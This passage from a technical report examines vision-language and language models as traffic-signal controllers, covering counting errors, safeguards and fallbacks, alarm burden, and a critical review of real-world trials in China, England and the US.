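|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vehicle | 24% | 36% | 41% |
| 3 vehicles | 2% | 14% | 24% |
| 5 vehicles | under 0.1% | 4% | 12% |
| 10 vehicles | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues used a gap of five vehicles to separate easy choices from hard ones in VLALight's first round of training. With errors of this size, about one in eight decisions at that gap would still be wrong.

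Most of these mistakes add little delay, because miscounts are most likely to reverse the order when the queues are nearly equal. In the example, suppose each phase serves one lane, a vehicle leaves every two seconds and each phase takes 30 seconds including the yellow. Either queue clears within one green. If the longer queue goes first, 6 drivers wait an extra 30 seconds, and if the shorter one goes first, 9 drivers do. The mistake therefore adds 90 vehicle-seconds of waiting, or 6 seconds for each of the 15 drivers. Because it happens only 24% of the time, the average added delay is about 1.4 seconds per driver. The next decision also uses a new count, and by then the queue left waiting is longer and easier to recognise as the longer one.

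Errors that repeat can keep delaying drivers on the same road. Suppose nine vehicles wait on one road and six on another, and a low morning sun hides four of every nine vehicles on the first road. The controller counts five against six and chooses the second road every time, as long as the queues stay the same. The first queue has to grow to 11 before the controller counts more than six vehicles in it. Drivers in that queue lose time at every decision until the sun moves, and again the next morning.

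A limited view can be even worse. If a camera sees only the first 8 vehicles in a queue, the count stays at 8 however long the queue grows, and any other road with 9 vehicles waiting gets the green light first. On a busy day, this could continue for an hour while the hidden queue blocks the junction behind it. Similarly, in Sim2Signal, MaxPressure coped with random errors but failed when detectors were stuck at zero. Guaranteeing every phase a turn limits the damage. This works best if the controller times the wait from its own record of past greens, as VLALight does, because a dirty lens can't corrupt that record.

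Averaging readings from several frames reduces only random errors. Averaging six independent readings would cut the standard deviation from 3 to 1.2 and the chance of mistaking the shorter queue for the longer one from 24% to 4%. But a lorry that hides two cars in one frame will probably hide them in the next five as well, so the real improvement would be smaller. *CountVideoBench* (2026) sets out to measure biases in how video-language models count, and for signal control such biases matter more than the average error. Someone could also tamper with a camera's view, so a city would have to plan for sabotage as well as bad weather.

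### A test set that would settle the question

The footage should come from cities' existing cameras at several junctions, including cameras that are dirty or badly placed. It should cover daylight, night, rain and low sun, with enough footage of each to report results separately. An average over all conditions could hide the fact that a model works well at noon but fails every evening. Most of the footage should show ordinary traffic, because that is where false alarms occur.

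People would supply the correct answers, but they should work from different footage than the model does. Someone counting from the same low camera would miss the same cars hidden behind a lorry, and the model's wrong count would be marked correct. A drone or a second, higher camera would show the hidden cars.

For each moment, the model would report the vehicles in each lane and which of them are stopped, any emergency vehicle and its lane, and any blocked lane. It should also be able to answer that it cannot see. Researchers could add questions that need more reasoning, like those *InterAct-Video* (2025) sets for urban traffic video. Asking the same questions about rendered copies of the scenes, as in the shadow-running test, would show how much the model's skill depends on clean pictures.

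The test set has to be large enough to catch rare errors. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3 / n. To show that it misses fewer than 5% of ambulances, it would need to recognise 60 different ones without a miss. VLMLight's traffic data lists 46 emergency vehicles across its three junctions, so a perfect score would only show that the miss rate is below about 6.5%.

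Testing for false alarms takes far more footage. A junction with four cameras and a decision every 30 seconds produces about 11,500 pictures a day, so one false ambulance in 10,000 pictures would mean about one unnecessary priority green a day. To show that its rate is no higher than that, a model would have to process 30,000 pictures of ordinary traffic without a false alarm, which is about 63 hours of footage from one such junction. Even more would be needed in practice, because a model that mistakes a white van for an ambulance in one picture will probably do the same in the next.

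Researchers should report misses and false alarms separately, and give both the average and the spread of the counting error in each lane. They should run the same test on a dedicated detector, the junction's existing video detection and a rule that always gives the usual count. If the VLM counts as well as the detector and also finds blocked lanes that the detector has no category for, it could replace the detector. If it finds the blocked lanes but counts less accurately, the controller should choose signal phases using the detector's counts, and the VLM should only report anything unusual.

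## Whether wrong decisions are caught in time

Even a vision-language model that reads traffic video well will sometimes make bad decisions, so a city needs to know which of them its other equipment would catch, and how soon. Signal equipment can stop a dangerous light display within half a second, but it offers much less protection when the model gives a green light to the wrong road and that green is permitted.

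### Five kinds of failure

The table sorts failures by what can catch them.

| Failure | Example | What can catch it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens | North–south and east–west are both green | Conflict monitor | Within half a second |
| Illegal timing | A one-second yellow | Limits in the controller, then the monitor | Before or just after it appears |
| Invalid or late output | The model names a phase that does not exist | Action mask, timeout, fallback controller | Before the lights change |
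| Permitted but harmful choice | A side road stays red for ten minutes | Limits on waiting, other sensors, sometimes only a person | Seconds to many minutes |
| Slow decline | Dirt builds up on a lens, or a supplier changes the model | Comparisons over time | Days or weeks |

Controller standards focus on what the lamps display. CEN's *Traffic signal controllers* (2017), the European safety standard, names four hazards: a missing red, a green for conflicting traffic, a wrong sequence and wrong timing. The list is open-ended, but a model that gives a normal green to an empty road while an ambulance waits elsewhere causes none of these four hazards.

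### Conflicting greens and illegal timings

A conflict monitor measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps, so it checks the actual signals rather than the controller's commands. Econolite's *Traffic Cabinet Components and Accessories* (2021) describes monitors that cover up to 16 channels, or sets of signals. Sixteen channels make 120 pairs, and a programming card specifies which pairs conflict.

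The monitor trips if two conflicting channels are on together for long enough. The City of Winnipeg sets the limit at 250 milliseconds and gives Caltrans' figure as 500. A car at 30 mph travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds and 22 feet in 500.

A separate flasher then takes over. Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires the flashing to continue even if someone removes both the controller and the monitor. TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* recommends that, after a malfunction, the signals flash red on every approach, which makes the junction an all-way stop.

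A VLM therefore can't keep conflicting greens lit, provided the monitor works and its card is correctly configured. But tripping the monitor is a poor way to handle a software error. Under FDOT's *Traffic Engineering Manual* (2009), the signals start flashing immediately, with no clearance interval, so a driver's green light may change straight to flashing red. Traffic Control Corporation, an equipment supplier, cites FHWA guidance that the flashing lasts until a technician resets the monitor. Running the intersection as an all-way stop for an hour could cause far more delay than the original mistake, so software should block a bad request before it reaches the lamps.

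Timing is easier to protect. According to the *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, the yellow, the red clearance and the flashing "don't walk" signal have fixed lengths under actuated control. A model that only chooses the next phase can't shorten them. If a model also set the length of the green, the controller could hold it between a minimum and a maximum. As a backup, Econolite's monitors switch the signals to flashing mode if a yellow is missing or too short.

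### Invalid and late answers

An action mask, like the one in Sim2Signal, blocks phases that aren't permitted, so the controller uses the highest-ranked phase that is. Which phases are permitted depends on the current phase, the minimum green time and the signal program. Suppose a model scores east–west left turns at 0.5, north–south straight on at 0.3 and east–west straight on at 0.2. If the left turns can't come next, the controller gives the green to north–south traffic going straight.

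The mask can leave the controller very few choices. In some settings that Al Rafi and colleagues tested in Sim2Signal, the rules forbade about 43% of phase changes. In the strictest setting, each phase had only one possible successor, so the controller could choose when to change phase but not which phase came next.

If a model outputs only its first choice and that choice is blocked, the software has no second choice to use, so it has to query the model again or use another controller. The software should also count blocked requests, because a sudden rise may mean that the model has changed or that someone has entered the wrong list of phases.

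A timeout deals with slow answers. The clock should start when the camera takes the picture. If no valid answer arrives by the deadline, another controller decides, and the software discards the late answer because it describes an old scene. VLALight's average of 3.9 seconds per decision is not enough to set that deadline, because rare delays also matter. A controller that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so even a delay that affects one decision in a thousand will occur about three times daily. Conventional equipment has a similar safeguard in that many monitors trip if the controller's regular pulse stops for a second or so.

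The fallback controller has to work when the VLM doesn't, so it should not depend on the same cameras. Actuated control with loops in the road meets that condition, and many junctions already have it. However, because actuated control can skip phases, a loop that stops registering vehicles could leave a road on red. The setting FHWA calls minimum recall prevents this by giving the phase its minimum green whether or not a vehicle is present.

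A fixed timer needs no detectors, so it is a sensible last step before flashing. The software should return control to the VLM only after several good answers in a row. Otherwise, a model with an intermittent fault could gain and lose control every 30 seconds.

### VLMLight's rule checker

VLMLight's emergency branch ends with a language model that checks the proposed phase. In a case study of an ambulance at Massy, Wang and colleagues write that this model verifies compliance with emergency-priority rules. But the model's published prompt defines a valid decision only as one from a list of available phases, and it contains no rule about ambulances, waiting times or pedestrians.

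Ordinary software can check whether a signal phase is permitted, and VLMLight's published algorithm already does this. If the phase the language model returns isn't on the list of permitted phases, the algorithm queries the model again, up to a set number of times, and then uses the learned policy that handles routine traffic. Each retry starts from the same proposal and the same list, so it can succeed only if the model's output happens to differ. The language model is useful mainly if it replaces a forbidden phase with a permitted one that still serves the ambulance.

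Removing the checker at Songdo made little difference. Without it, emergency vehicles waited an average of 8.12 seconds instead of 7.48, and their trips took 49.96 seconds instead of 48.88. However, the main results list the full system's trip time as 49.88 seconds, which would reduce the checker's saving to 0.08 seconds per trip.

Wang and colleagues say invalid actions were rare but don't report how many there were. The model that chooses the phase already has the list of permitted phases in its instructions, which probably helps. A checker might matter more in a different design. Wang and colleagues report frequent action errors in Vanilla-VLM, which lacks the step that sorts the scene descriptions by phase.

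Invalid actions were rare, but a valid action can still be a bad decision. The rule checker can't prevent delays like those with the smaller VLM, which probably missed some emergency vehicles. If the description leaves out an ambulance, VLMLight normally uses its routine branch, which has no rule checker and picks a phase that is legal anyway.

The fallback to the learned policy has a similar limit. The policy uses traffic figures rather than the VLM's descriptions, so it would keep working if a camera failed. But those figures don't include vehicle type, so an ambulance would lose its priority whenever the emergency branch fell back to that policy.

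Another fault is less serious. The model that picks the branch may also return a stop message, and the algorithm runs the emergency branch after any reply other than the routine branch's name. A garbled reply would therefore lead to a slower decision but would not deprive an ambulance of priority.

### Permitted choices that do harm

The controller needs a limit on waiting to guarantee every phase a turn. If the limit is three minutes, the controller would have to give a phase a green after six 30-second decisions without one, provided someone may be waiting.

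Acting early matters because the total waiting time grows with the square of the length of the red. If one vehicle arrives every ten seconds, the vehicles that arrive during a red of T seconds wait a total of

waiting = 0.1 × T² / 2

A two-minute red costs 720 vehicle-seconds, and a ten-minute red costs 18,000.

To keep a queue from blocking the next junction, a detector near the far end of the road can report when a vehicle has been stopped over the detector for, say, 20 seconds. The action mask can then remove the phases that would send more traffic into that road.

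If the model fails to recognize an ambulance, the mistake is harder to catch because the ambulance is still counted as an ordinary vehicle. Detecting the mistake requires another source of information, such as preemption equipment or the ambulance service's own location data.

Loops can expose a badly misread queue. With one loop where vehicles enter the road and another at the stop line, software can calculate

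queue now = earlier queue + vehicles in − vehicles out

If 4 vehicles were waiting, and 12 more have arrived and 7 have left, the queue should be 9 vehicles, so a VLM that reports 2 has undercounted by 7.

Whether a difference of 7 should raise an alarm depends on how accurate the two counts normally are. Suppose their errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 vehicles for the VLM and 2 for the loops. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of

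√(3² + 2²) = 3.6

An alarm set to a difference of 7 vehicles between the two devices' counts would go off in about 5% of comparisons even when both devices were working normally. It would detect the error about 92% of the time if glare hid 12 vehicles from the camera, but only 29% of the time if a lorry hid 5, although missing 5 vehicles can easily change which phase gets the green light.

The loop total also drifts, because each vehicle that one loop misses leaves the total too high or too low until software resets it. Software can do this when the queue has clearly emptied, for example near the end of a long green when no more vehicles are crossing the stop line.

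When the camera and the loops disagree, the software still has to determine which is wrong. Some loop faults are reported automatically. A GlobalSpec summary of the US cabinet standard NEMA TS 2 lists diagnostic reports for broken circuits, short circuits and abnormal electrical readings, and Ohio DOT's *733 Traffic Signal Controller Material* has controllers log detectors that report a vehicle constantly or never. A VLM, by contrast, can fluently describe a frozen picture. Radar could settle the disagreement because it works in darkness and glare. Without a third sensor, acting on the longer queue estimate is usually safer, because an unnecessary green wastes half a minute while a neglected queue keeps growing.

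### Signs of doubt and unfamiliar pictures

Software can also look for signs that the model is unsure. A language model calculates a probability for each word it might output, and a low probability for the chosen phase can be a warning. The software can also ask the model the same question several times. If five readings of one picture give 9, 9, 8, 9 and 9 vehicles, the count is at least stable. If they give 3, 14, 6, 11 and 9, the software should not use it.

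Repeated readings require more time or more hardware. VLMLight takes 5.12 seconds to describe the scene at Songdo, so five readings one after another would take about 26 seconds, and running them all at once would need roughly five times the hardware. Like averaging, repeated readings also miss errors that repeat, such as those caused by a low sun.

An unfamiliar-input detector checks the picture, not the model's answer. A neural network converts each picture to a list of numbers, and software measures how far that list is from those of ordinary pictures of the same junction. If the alarm threshold is set so that 99% of ordinary pictures fall within it, the other 1% will cause false alarms. Four cameras that each supply a picture every 30 seconds produce 11,520 pictures a day, which would result in about 115 false alarms a day.

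Such a detector should catch a blacked-out lens or heavy fog. It would probably miss an ambulance, which covers only a small part of the image, or a video feed frozen on an ordinary scene. Comparing each frame with the previous one would reveal a frozen feed.

The detector also conflicts with the main reason for using a VLM. Supporters of direct control hope that a VLM will cope with events such as a fallen tree or a police officer in the road, but a strict detector would reject pictures of those events. As a compromise, the VLM could report what it sees to staff during such events while a conventional controller chooses the phases. VLMLight has neither safeguard, so its results don't show how many misreadings either would catch.

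### What a written reason can show

In VLMLight, the models that write the reasons for decisions receive only the VLM's description of the image, so their reasons do not show that the VLM read the image correctly. If the description wrongly mentions an ambulance on the west arm, the planning model can still give a sensible reason for a green on that arm. The rule checker's prompt even includes a sample explanation that begins "The image depicts", although the checker receives only text.

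When VLMLight misses an ambulance, it uses its routine branch, where the learned policy produces no explanation. An auditor who reads only the explanations would see the false alarms but none of the misses.

Even when one model both interprets the picture and explains the decision, its explanation is not independent evidence that the decision was right. If the model mistakes a white van for an ambulance, the explanation will probably repeat the mistake. An auditor has to check the picture or a separate source, such as the ambulance service's records.

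Written reasons are still useful if the city stores them with the pictures and the intermediate text, because an investigator can then find the step that went wrong. If the picture and the description both show an ambulance on the west arm, but the phase-by-phase summary lists it under north–south, then the VLM read the scene correctly and the error came from the step that matched roads to phases. A learned policy that outputs only a phase number gives the investigator no intermediate steps to check.

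Software can also use the text to flag contradictions, such as a decision whose stated reason mentions an ambulance on the west arm but which gives a green light only to the north and south arms. An auditor can also compare the reported ambulances with the times when real ones passed. The auditor could then count missed ambulances as well as false alarms, but only if the logs include routine decisions.

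### Slow decline

A lens that gets slightly dirtier each week may never produce one obvious error. The total number of disagreements between the camera and the loops can reveal the change much sooner. If 5% of 2,880 daily comparisons normally raise an alarm, the expected number is 144. If the comparisons are independent, the standard deviation is

√(2,880 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 11.7

A day with 200 alarms is nearly five standard deviations above normal, even though the alarm rate has risen only from 5% to 7%. But real disagreements cluster, for instance during a rainstorm, so a city should compare each day with earlier days of similar traffic and weather.

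A change of model needs a different check, because it can happen overnight. Before a new version controls anything, engineers can run it on a stored set of pictures with known answers and compare its errors with the old version's. They should repeat the test after changing the instructions or the image settings, which can also affect the model's answers. Software can detect that a camera has turned by checking whether fixed objects, such as the stop line and the kerb, are still in the same part of the picture.

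### How many alarms a person would have to answer

The rates in this example are assumed. A controller makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, and 1% of them are wrong. An alarm catches 90% of the wrong decisions but also goes off for 5% of the right ones.

There are about 29 wrong decisions a day, and the alarm catches 26 of them. It also goes off for 143 of the 2,851 right decisions. In total it goes off about 168 times a day, and only 15% of those alarms are for wrong decisions. The table also shows what happens with a better model or a more precise alarm. In every row, the alarm catches 90% of wrong decisions.

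| Wrong decisions | False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Wrong decisions missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 168 | 15% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 40 | 65% | 2.9 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 146 | 2% | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 17 | 15% | 0.3 |

Making the model ten times more accurate barely reduces the number of alarms, because most of them were already false. It also makes each alarm less believable, since the share of alarms that are real falls from 15% to 2%.

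At the original rates, an operator who spent one minute on each alarm would need nearly three hours a day for a single junction. Fifty junctions would produce an alarm every ten seconds, day and night. The operator would often be too late anyway, because a 25-second green may be over by the time they have seen the alarm, opened the camera view and judged the scene.

The first response to an alarm should therefore be automatic. If each alarm hands one decision to the fallback controller, the fallback takes over about 6% of the VLM's decisions, most of them unnecessarily. When the fallback is a well-tuned actuated controller, the only loss from a false alarm is whatever advantage the VLM would have had for the next 30 seconds. However, alarms about emergency vehicles should go to staff through a separate channel, because the fallback may not give an ambulance priority.

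Operators are more useful for errors that persist. Suppose the software calls an operator only after two alarms in a row. An error that lasts for both decisions has an 81% chance of setting off both alarms. If false alarms are independent, the chance of two in a row is 5% × 5% = 0.25%, which gives about seven false calls a day. In practice there would be more, because whatever causes one false alarm, such as rain on the lens, often causes the next. But an operator can respond to rain on the lens, for example by keeping the junction on its fallback controller until the weather clears.

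Reviewers should also check a sample of decisions that raised no alarm, because reviewing only the alarms won't uncover errors that triggered none. At the original rates, someone who checks 50 such decisions a day at one junction would find a missed error about once every 19 days. Pooling samples from many similar junctions would give an estimate of the miss rate sooner.

### Testing the safeguards with deliberate faults

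Highway agencies already test conflict monitors by deliberately creating faults. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Test Method for NEMA Type Traffic Controller Cabinet, 300 Series (Type 170/2070)* (2024) instructs staff to connect the monitor to a device that simulates power failures and conflicting signals, and to record any failure to respond. The City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) describes a similar test at the junction, with a police officer directing traffic.

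A VLM controller needs the same kind of testing, first in a simulator and then with recorded video from the junction, so that the faults can't affect anyone. Engineers could freeze one camera, hide a lane or add an ambulance to the picture. They could delete the ambulance from a correct description to see whether any later part of the system restores it. They could also make the model return a forbidden phase, answer 20 seconds late or not answer at all.

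Simple code can check for forbidden phases and late answers, so the safeguards should catch every one, and a single miss would point to a bug. For misread queues and missed ambulances, tests should measure the catch rate for each type and size of error, since an alarm that catches 12 hidden vehicles may overlook 5. The results should include how long it took for the fallback to take over and how long drivers were delayed in the meantime.

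The same system also has to run for weeks without added faults, including in rain and at night, to measure its false alarms. Some tests should combine faults, such as a camera blinded by the sun at a junction where a loop has already failed, because a cross-check is useless when both its inputs are wrong.

The handover from the VLM to the fallback controller needs its own tests. If the VLM fails while someone is halfway across the road, the fallback controller has to finish the pedestrian clearance before it starts another phase. The tests should also show whether an ambulance keeps its green if the VLM fails just after choosing it.

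## What trials on real roads have measured

Several kinds of AI controller now run traffic signals on real streets, including at least one language model. Their developers and operators report faster traffic and shorter queues, but no published trial clearly involves a vision-language model. Many of the results compare one period with an earlier one, so factors other than the controller may explain part of the improvement.

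Evidence from real roads is recent. In 2021, *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* presented only a realistic simulation of a junction in Lemgo, Germany, as a step towards using a learned controller on real roads.

### Beijing's pilot at Sidaokou

In Haidian, a district of Beijing, an AI system adjusts the signals at 19 junctions, 13 of them around Sidaokou. *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) describes the system at ZKBRAIN, a local technology company. Cameras and other sensors track vehicles and pedestrians, and software builds a 3D copy of the traffic. A large AI model then analyses the flow, queue lengths and congestion, and can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. At a congested junction, the system lengthens the green light by 1 to 15 seconds without waiting for an operator.

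Around Sidaokou, average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (June 2026). The article doesn't say who measured these changes, over what period or how. People's Daily Online's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026) gives the same figures and credits the state broadcaster CCTV, so both articles may rely on the same source. The speed and congestion figures may also come from a single measurement, because many congestion indices are calculated from travel times, and a 21% rise in speed shortens a trip by about 17% (1 − 1/1.21).

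In July, Beijing Daily's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) reported only that travel had noticeably improved in the pilot area. Its figures of 22.7% fewer traffic violations and 30% fewer crashes come from a junction at Changchun Jie, in another district, where engineers had removed a contraflow lane, widened the cycle lane and improved the left-turn signals.

The headline of a third story, Beijing News Radio's *北京AI大模型管理红绿灯，上半年重点路口零亡人事故* (2026), pairs the AI model with zero deaths at key junctions in the first half of the year. The count covers 100 key junctions across the city, and the story does not link it to the pilot. Even a count of zero at the 13 pilot junctions would prove little. If each junction averaged one fatal crash every ten years, the 13 together would average 0.65 fatal crashes in six months, and there would be about a 52% chance of having none.

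None of these accounts describes the model as a VLM or cites an evaluation. They use a Chinese term meaning "large model", which can refer to a language model or another kind of large neural network. The model apparently works from traffic figures that other software extracts from the cameras.

A 2025 draft plan for what appears to be the same project suggests that the city may not have required one. The Zhongguancun Science City Administrative Committee's *海淀区双智城市交通示范应用场景项目方案（征求意见稿）* offered up to 26 million yuan, half of it payable only after the system met its targets. For signals, the targets were at least 25 junctions and at least 100 candidate timing plans per junction every 10 seconds. The draft set no target for travel time or safety, so a supplier could have collected the full payment without showing that traffic moved better. The final contract may have been different, but if it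 kept the draft targets, 19 junctions and 200 plans in 50 seconds (40 every 10 seconds) fall short of both.

The press accounts contrast the system with fixed-time signals. A harder test would be to compare it with conventional adaptive control, which Beijing already has in Tongzhou district. According to *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a case study from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, the signals there use cameras and detectors, and run separately at quiet times and as a coordinated network at peak hours.

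### Shanghai's model at 360 junctions

Shanghai's police have tested a large model on a much bigger scale, in a trial that began in March 2025 and had reached 360 junctions by the end of that year. Yang (2026), reporting from a police press conference, writes that the model analyses traffic and generates plans for the signals. It is unclear whether the model controls the signals or advises the officers who do. The police trained it on more than 950,000 items of traffic knowledge, which suggests that it is a language model but doesn't show that it can process images.

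Average speed at these junctions rose from 21.87 to 24.53 km/h, which saves a driver about 18 seconds per kilometre. Yang and Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) both report an increase of 12.9%, although the two speeds imply 12.2%. The speeds come from an outside navigation service, so this result has a clearer origin than Beijing's.

In the trial, the model at first mistook cars that had stopped briefly to let pedestrians cross for a sign of congestion. The police collected more than 6,000 typical cases of vehicles held up in a junction and retrained the model five times, which raised the accuracy of its alerts from 84.4% to 96.7%. If accuracy means the share of alerts that were right, false alerts fell from about one in six to one in thirty. The tests of VLMLight and VLALight could not have revealed this mistake, because their simulated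 junctions had no pedestrians.

### A language model that reads text

Zou and colleagues' text-only model, Traffic-R1, is the clearest case of a language model controlling real signals. In an unnamed Chinese city, it runs ten important junctions that more than 55,000 drivers pass through each day. Other software has to turn traffic data from roadside sensors into structured text before the model can use it.

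In a six-week A/B test, the average queue was 34.5 under manual control and 31.3 under Traffic-R1, a 9% reduction. The maximum queue fell by 4%, from 50.3 to 48.1. Staff time fell from a little over two hours to a little over half an hour. The results table omits the unit for the queues and the day-to-day variation, so it's hard to judge whether a difference of 3.2 could be chance. Three of the seven researchers also list a company, PCITECH, as an affiliation, so the evaluation was not independent.

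An A/B test is stronger than a before-and-after comparison if it alternates between manual control and the model at the same junctions. If manual control ran in all the early weeks and the model in all the later ones, the test would have the same weaknesses as a before-and-after comparison.

Manual control may also be easy to beat. In simulation on one Jinan dataset, average travel time under Traffic-R1 was 40% shorter than under a fixed timer but only 1.5% shorter than under MaxPressure, an adaptive controller. Traffic-R1's advantage on real roads might likewise be smaller against a good adaptive controller.

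The trial is therefore some evidence that a language model can make reasonable signal decisions on a real street when it receives the traffic data as text. Zou and colleagues' list of future work includes a version that reads road images directly.

### Controllers without a language model

*FuzzyLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves much less to a learned program. A simple rule selects the phase with the most waiting vehicles, and reinforcement learning sets only how long the green lasts. The green can't be shorter than the time pedestrians need to cross or longer than a set maximum. Radar and cameras supply the vehicle positions, and the software reconstructs readings that were corrupted on the way to the controller.

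Li and colleagues ran FuzzyLight for three months at 22 junctions, 4 in one city and 18 in another, and compared it with one month of timings set by experts. The cities are probably Lanzhou and Qingyang, because the paper thanks their police. The table shows the changes they measured.

| Time of day | City 1: vehicles served | City 1: stops | City 2: vehicles served | City 2: stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
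| Peak | +36% | −46% | +24% | −38% |
| Normal daytime | +22% | −11% | +37% | −4% |
| Off-peak | +3% | −48% | +5% | −50% |

The abstract gives the gain in traffic efficiency as 48%. The only figure that matches is the drop in stops in City 1 at off-peak times, when the signals have the least effect.

The increases in vehicles served are also suspiciously large. Suppose a junction in City 2 served 1,000 vehicles an hour in normal daytime under the old timings and 1,370 under FuzzyLight. If 1,370 had been arriving all along, 370 more vehicles would have been left waiting every hour under the old timings, or 2,220 over the six hours that count as normal daytime. Spread across 12 lanes, at 7 metres per vehicle, they would form queues about 1.3 kilometres long, on roads only 400 or 800 metres long. Clearing such queues should also have cut stops by much more than 4%. A likelier explanation is that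 more vehicles arrived during the trial than during the month of expert timings.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested model predictive control at 24 junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee, working with the engineers who run them. Their paper, *Traffic Signal Control for Large-Scale Urban Traffic Networks*, is listed among Oak Ridge National Laboratory's research. Cameras measured the traffic flow, and the controller was designed to reduce the number of vehicles on all the roads in the area while following US rules for signal timing. Park and colleagues report "significant performance improvements" over the existing method, but the abstract gives no figures. The trial is relevant here because it combined cameras with automatic control on real streets without a VLM.

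The controller in San Anselmo, California, runs a single junction known as the Hub. It simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best of the permitted timing plans. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) reports that time spent at the junction fell by about 30%.

An adaptive system called FUSION predicts traffic and adjusts the signals automatically at 57 sites in the Tees Valley, in north-east England. It saved 5,000 hours of travel in a year at six monitored sites, according to Tees Valley Combined Authority's *More Than Six Months Of Waits Slashed On Tees Valley Roads* (2026). One junction accounted for 2,780 of those hours. The authority doesn't explain in the announcement how it calculated the savings or chose the six sites.

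At least one of the six figures seems to be older than the full year of results. The list gives a saving of 300 hours for the junction of the A66 and A135 in Stockton. Nine months earlier, Tees Valley Combined Authority's *Cutting-Edge Technology Set To Slash Wait Times And Boost Bus Reliability* (2025) gave an estimate of up to 300 hours, assuming 500,000 journeys a year. That is about 2 seconds per journey. The same announcement reported that average daily delay there had fallen by almost a third, which makes a very small saving for each driver sound much larger.

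Google's Green Light has the least authority of these systems because it only suggests signal timings, and local engineers decide whether to use them. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* describes early positive results, including at five junctions in Seattle.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

A comparison between two periods credits the new controller with everything that changed between them:

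measured change = effect of the controller + effect of everything else

Traffic varies with the season, and even a small change in traffic can greatly change the delay at a busy junction. In a simple model of a queue with random arrivals, the average time to get through is

time in seconds = 3,600 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both quantities in vehicles per hour. If the capacity is 1,000 and 950 vehicles arrive, each takes 72 seconds. If school holidays reduce arrivals to 900, each takes 36. Traffic has fallen by only 5%, but the delay has halved. Real signals don't follow this formula exactly, though delay at them also climbs steeply near capacity.

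A second project in the Tees Valley illustrates the problem. It uses a digital twin, a live computer model of the road network, to detect disruption and change the signals without human involvement. Aimsun's *Award-winning Digital Twin Cuts Delays and Improves Bus Reliability for Tees Valley* (2025) reports that the system cut delays for all traffic by nearly 14% in trials that covered the summer months. If the earlier measurements came from term time, the school holidays alone could have cut delays by that much. FuzzyLight has a similar weakness, because at least two of its three months can't be compared with the same month under the old timings.

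Demand also changes over longer periods, which can make a controller look better or worse than it is. Yang notes that the number of vehicles registered in Shanghai, now about 5.9 million, keeps growing. If traffic at the 360 junctions grew too, the model's effect may have been larger than the 12% rise in speed.

Regression to the mean is harder to notice. Cities tend to test new signals where congestion is worst, and some of those junctions were only having an unusually bad month. Their delay would have fallen anyway. The expected delay in the next period is

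average + r × (measured delay − average)

where r is the share of a junction's difference from the average that tends to last. Suppose the average delay across a city is 60 seconds, a group of junctions has just measured 100, and r is 0.7. The expected delay next time is 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88 seconds, a 12% improvement with no change to the signals.

Shanghai's police started with important and congested junctions, so some of their gain may have arisen this way. Averaging over 360 junctions doesn't remove the effect if the police chose most of them for the same reason. But the effect would be small if they chose junctions using years of data rather than one bad month.

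Other changes on the road can coincide with a trial. If roadworks closed one of two lanes during the earlier period and finished before the new controller started, the road's capacity would roughly double. In Haidian, the AI system also tracks illegal lane changes and other violations. If the police began using it for enforcement around Sidaokou when the new signal timings started, fewer violations could account for some of the 21% rise in speed.

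A trial can overstate a controller's benefit if drivers switch to a junction because it has become faster. The junction then serves more vehicles without helping the city as a whole. Such switching might explain part of FuzzyLight's increase in vehicles served. A controller can also move its queue to the next junction, where nobody is measuring. Savings at six of the Tees Valley's 57 sites don't show what happened at the other 51.

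Measuring similar junctions that kept their old signals would remove much of this uncertainty. If delay fell from 60 seconds to 48 at the trial junctions and from 60 to 54 at the others, the controller would account for only 6 of the 12 seconds saved. The Shanghai speeds and FuzzyLight percentages are raw changes, without this correction. Li and colleagues had little choice, because the authorities, citing safety, allowed them to compare FuzzyLight only with the existing timings.

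### Few failures reach the public

None of these accounts describes a system that a city withdrew or a junction where traffic got worse. This is only weak evidence that failures are rare, because most of the figures come from people who built, bought or promoted the systems and have little reason to announce a disappointing trial.

Reporting only selected sites can make an ineffective controller look effective. If a new controller had no effect at 57 junctions, but the measured change in delay varied between them by chance with a standard deviation of 10%, the six best junctions would show an average reduction in delay of about 17%. The Tees Valley authority may well have chosen its six sites before it saw any results, but a reader can't tell from the announcement.

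The problems that developers do describe are mostly ordinary. Li and colleagues mention sensors that lag or disconnect in bad weather, and sudden surges of traffic that fill a junction with waiting vehicles. In Shanghai, a large model failed to distinguish drivers giving way to pedestrians from congestion, which is the most specific error described in such a model's reading of real traffic.

The effect of model hallucinations on real traffic remains largely unmeasured. Zou and colleagues write that they could not analyse in detail how often hallucination destabilizes Traffic-R1 across large-scale traffic, or collect drivers' reactions, because of the small scale of the deployment, limits set by the traffic agencies, and the cost of long trials. A six-week trial at ten junctions could show whether queues got shorter on ordinary days, but it would probably include few of the rare events that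 cause the most concern.

### Which kinds of controller have road evidence

Conventional adaptive and predictive controllers, including several that get their traffic data from cameras, have the broadest record of trials on real roads. FuzzyLight adds some evidence for reinforcement learning in a restricted role, and Traffic-R1 adds some for a language model that reads text. The large models in Beijing and Shanghai have also run on real streets, but it is unclear what kind of models they are.

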